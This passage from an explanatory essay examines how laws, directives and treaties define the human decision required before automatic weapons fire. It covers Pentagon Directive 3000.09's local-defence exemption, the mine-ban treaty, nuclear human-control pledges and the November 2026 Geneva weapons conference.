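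Penrose answered that Congress had approved by paying for the research and equipment. The judges were unimpressed, and one said that appropriating money doesn't amount to approval. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, said a vote in Congress would remove only half of her client's objection, because the president would still be handing his discretion to a computer.

Penrose had a better argument about time. He imagined a submarine off Washington whose missile would land in three minutes this year and "maybe 90 seconds next year". He asked whether the Constitution prevented Congress and the president from preparing a response to such an attack. Four decades later, Michael used the same 90-second figure, but to defend interception. Brisson had already conceded that Johnson's claim did not cover interceptors, including those of the Star Wars missile defense program.

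The judges also pressed her on whether the capability existed. She said it did, then agreed that the government was still developing it, then said again that it existed. The National Security Archive (2019) has since published a memo that gives her some support, showing that the US nuclear war plan already had an option to launch under attack by the autumn of 1979. But a president would still have to choose that option, so Johnson's case rested on his claim that the president would have no time to judge.

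No court ever declared launch on warning unconstitutional. In a 1988 opinion by Judge Beezer, the Ninth Circuit addressed another challenge to the policy from a California resident, very probably Johnson. British women and two members of Congress brought a separate suit against the cruise missiles, which met the same obstacle. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* recounts that a federal court dismissed it in July 1984 because there were no "judicially manageable standards" for deciding it. These dismissals leave the decision about automatic retaliation to Congress and the executive branch, which would build it, but they don't endorse it.

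### The Pentagon's exemption for local defence

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service.

The 2023 version exempts some defensive systems from that review. The main exemption has several conditions:

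- An operator supervises the weapon and can step in to stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
- It engages objects, not people.
- It provides local defence, either of a base with people in it or of a vehicle or ship with people aboard.
- It intercepts attacks that come too fast, or in too great a number, for the usual procedures.

A related exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. Both exemptions exist because Phalanx and similar weapons had been in service for decades before the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and senior officials had little to learn from reviewing them again.

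Of Michael's two examples, only the laser above sleeping soldiers would qualify for the main exemption, and only if someone were watching it. Golden Dome's autonomous weapons would need the senior review, because a shield for a whole country isn't local defence. A howitzer that automatically shelled the apparent source of a mortar round wouldn't qualify either, since it wouldn't be intercepting anything and might hit people. The directive thus treats interception differently from return fire, though it doesn't use those terms for the distinction.

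Under the exemption, an operator must be able to veto the system's actions as well as arm it. The directive requires a design that lets the operator intervene, but it can't guarantee time to think. When a missile is six seconds away, the operator may have little practical chance to use the veto.

The directive also excludes mines and cyber weapons, so it wouldn't have limited an automatic cyber counterattack like the one Snowden described.

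The exemption's terms may be about to change. The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Dropping "local" from a new version could exempt a national shield from review, and dropping "operator-supervised" would remove the veto.

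### Mines that a victim sets off

The 1997 mine-ban treaty makes the clearest distinction between a response that a person starts and one that a sensor starts. It bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode when a person is present, comes near or touches them. The definition excludes mines that a soldier deliberately detonates.

The treaty can allow or forbid the same device depending on how it is set off. The American Claymore is a small box that sprays steel balls in one direction. The treaty allows a soldier to watch the ground in front of it and fire it by pressing a switch, but not to connect it to a tripwire and leave.

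Whether a mine is set off by a tripwire or by a soldier with a switch, a person chose the place, armed the mine and meant it to hit an enemy. But the person who trips the wire may be a farmer, or a child born after the war ended, so the treaty doesn't accept the argument that the victim set off the mine and could have stayed away. A soldier with a switch can at least see who is coming and hold fire. The treaty therefore requires a person to decide at the moment of the explosion, though it can't guarantee a good decision, since a frightened soldier may press the switch at a noise in the dark.

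The treaty doesn't ban all weapons that their victims trigger. It doesn't cover mines designed to explode under vehicles, even though a bus may set one off as easily as a tank. The drafters cared about what a weapon was likely to hit as well as who triggered it. An automatic gun that fires only at missiles would raise few of their concerns.

Five countries that border Russia have left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it would stop applying the treaty, although under the treaty's terms a country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

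These governments argued that Russia, which never joined the treaty, had become so threatening that they needed every means of slowing an invasion. They didn't argue that a mine leaves the choice to people. An army that mines a fenced strip of its own border during an invasion knows a good deal about who will walk there, but the mine may still work decades later, when that knowledge is out of date. The withdrawals are strong evidence that governments that feel endangered can abandon a rule requiring a human decision, even after more than 160 countries have accepted it.

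### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear commitments are weaker in form. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their political statement included no definitions and no means of checking compliance. On an ordinary reading, it requires a person to decide on a particular strike. But a leader who turned on an automatic system during a crisis could say that he had controlled the decision by doing so.

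The US defence act for the following year, which Biden signed in December 2024, is harder to satisfy that way. Its principle of "positive human actions" covers the steps that carry out a president's order, such as launch crews turning their keys. Perimeter would violate this principle even with officers in its bunker, because it bypasses the missiles' own crews. But the principle appears in a statement of policy, which says that AI "should not" compromise it, whereas Section 224 says that no agency "may" support the forbidden systems. A 2023 bill would have banned spending on nuclear launches without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

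In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on AI in nuclear command. It urged nuclear-armed countries to keep such systems under human control and to declare that the systems would not initiate the use of nuclear weapons on their own. The United States and Russia voted against it. They may not have objected to all of it, and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop. But the vote suggests that neither country wanted the General Assembly to set the terms.

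The defence act and the resolution have a gap because both are about AI, even though the automatic trigger that Korobushin described would not need it. The Lima statement covers such a machine better, since its sentence on nuclear weapons is about who decides, whatever the technology.

After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is so loose that an engineer who writes a firing rule would count as involved in every shot that follows.

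### Where arming alone is enough

| Text | What it covers | Human decision it requires | Would arming alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 224 (1987) | Missile defence in the boost and post-boost phases | Starting to fire | Probably not, but the wording leaves room |
| Directive 3000.09, general standard | Autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" judgement | Possibly |
| Directive 3000.09, exemption | Supervised local defence | Arming and a possible veto | No |
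| Mine-ban treaty (1997) | Mines aimed at people | Setting off the mine | No |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | Use of nuclear weapons | "The decision to use" them | Arguably |
| US defence act (2024) | AI in carrying out a nuclear order | Actions after the president decides | No, but it is only a policy |
| General Assembly (2025) | AI in nuclear command | Starting the decision to use them | Probably not, but it isn't binding |
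| Trump and Xi (2026), as Bessent described it | Military decisions made with AI | Some involvement | Yes, on a loose reading |

The laws and agreements that clearly require a person to do more than arm a weapon name an action, such as setting off a mine or stopping a gun. Others use general words such as "control", "judgement" and "involved", which arming the weapon might satisfy. Diplomats often prefer general words because governments that disagree can all accept them, but each government can then decide for itself whether switching on the weapon is enough.

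Almost none of the texts cover recalling or destroying a weapon after launch. The closest provision is the directive's requirement that an operator be able to stop an engagement, which is of little use once a missile has left its silo.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had a chance to agree on something more definite at their review conference in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

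Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its operative parts as disputed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the planned treaty became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still committed the parties to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

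According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Those laws do apply to whoever orders an attack with such a weapon, but lawyers still disagree about whether a person must confirm the individual target or may leave that to the machine, so citing existing law doesn't settle what human control requires.

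A group of experts now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. It must recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, which the conference left open. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

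Løvold considers the mandate non-committal and points out that Russia and the United States can each veto any later move towards binding rules. His pessimism about a treaty seems justified, since a government gives up little by agreeing to draft something it can reject. The work could still be useful if the experts specify what a person must do, and when. If an instrument requires only "human control", Turkey could still say, as it did in September, that authorising a weapon's mission beforehand is enough.
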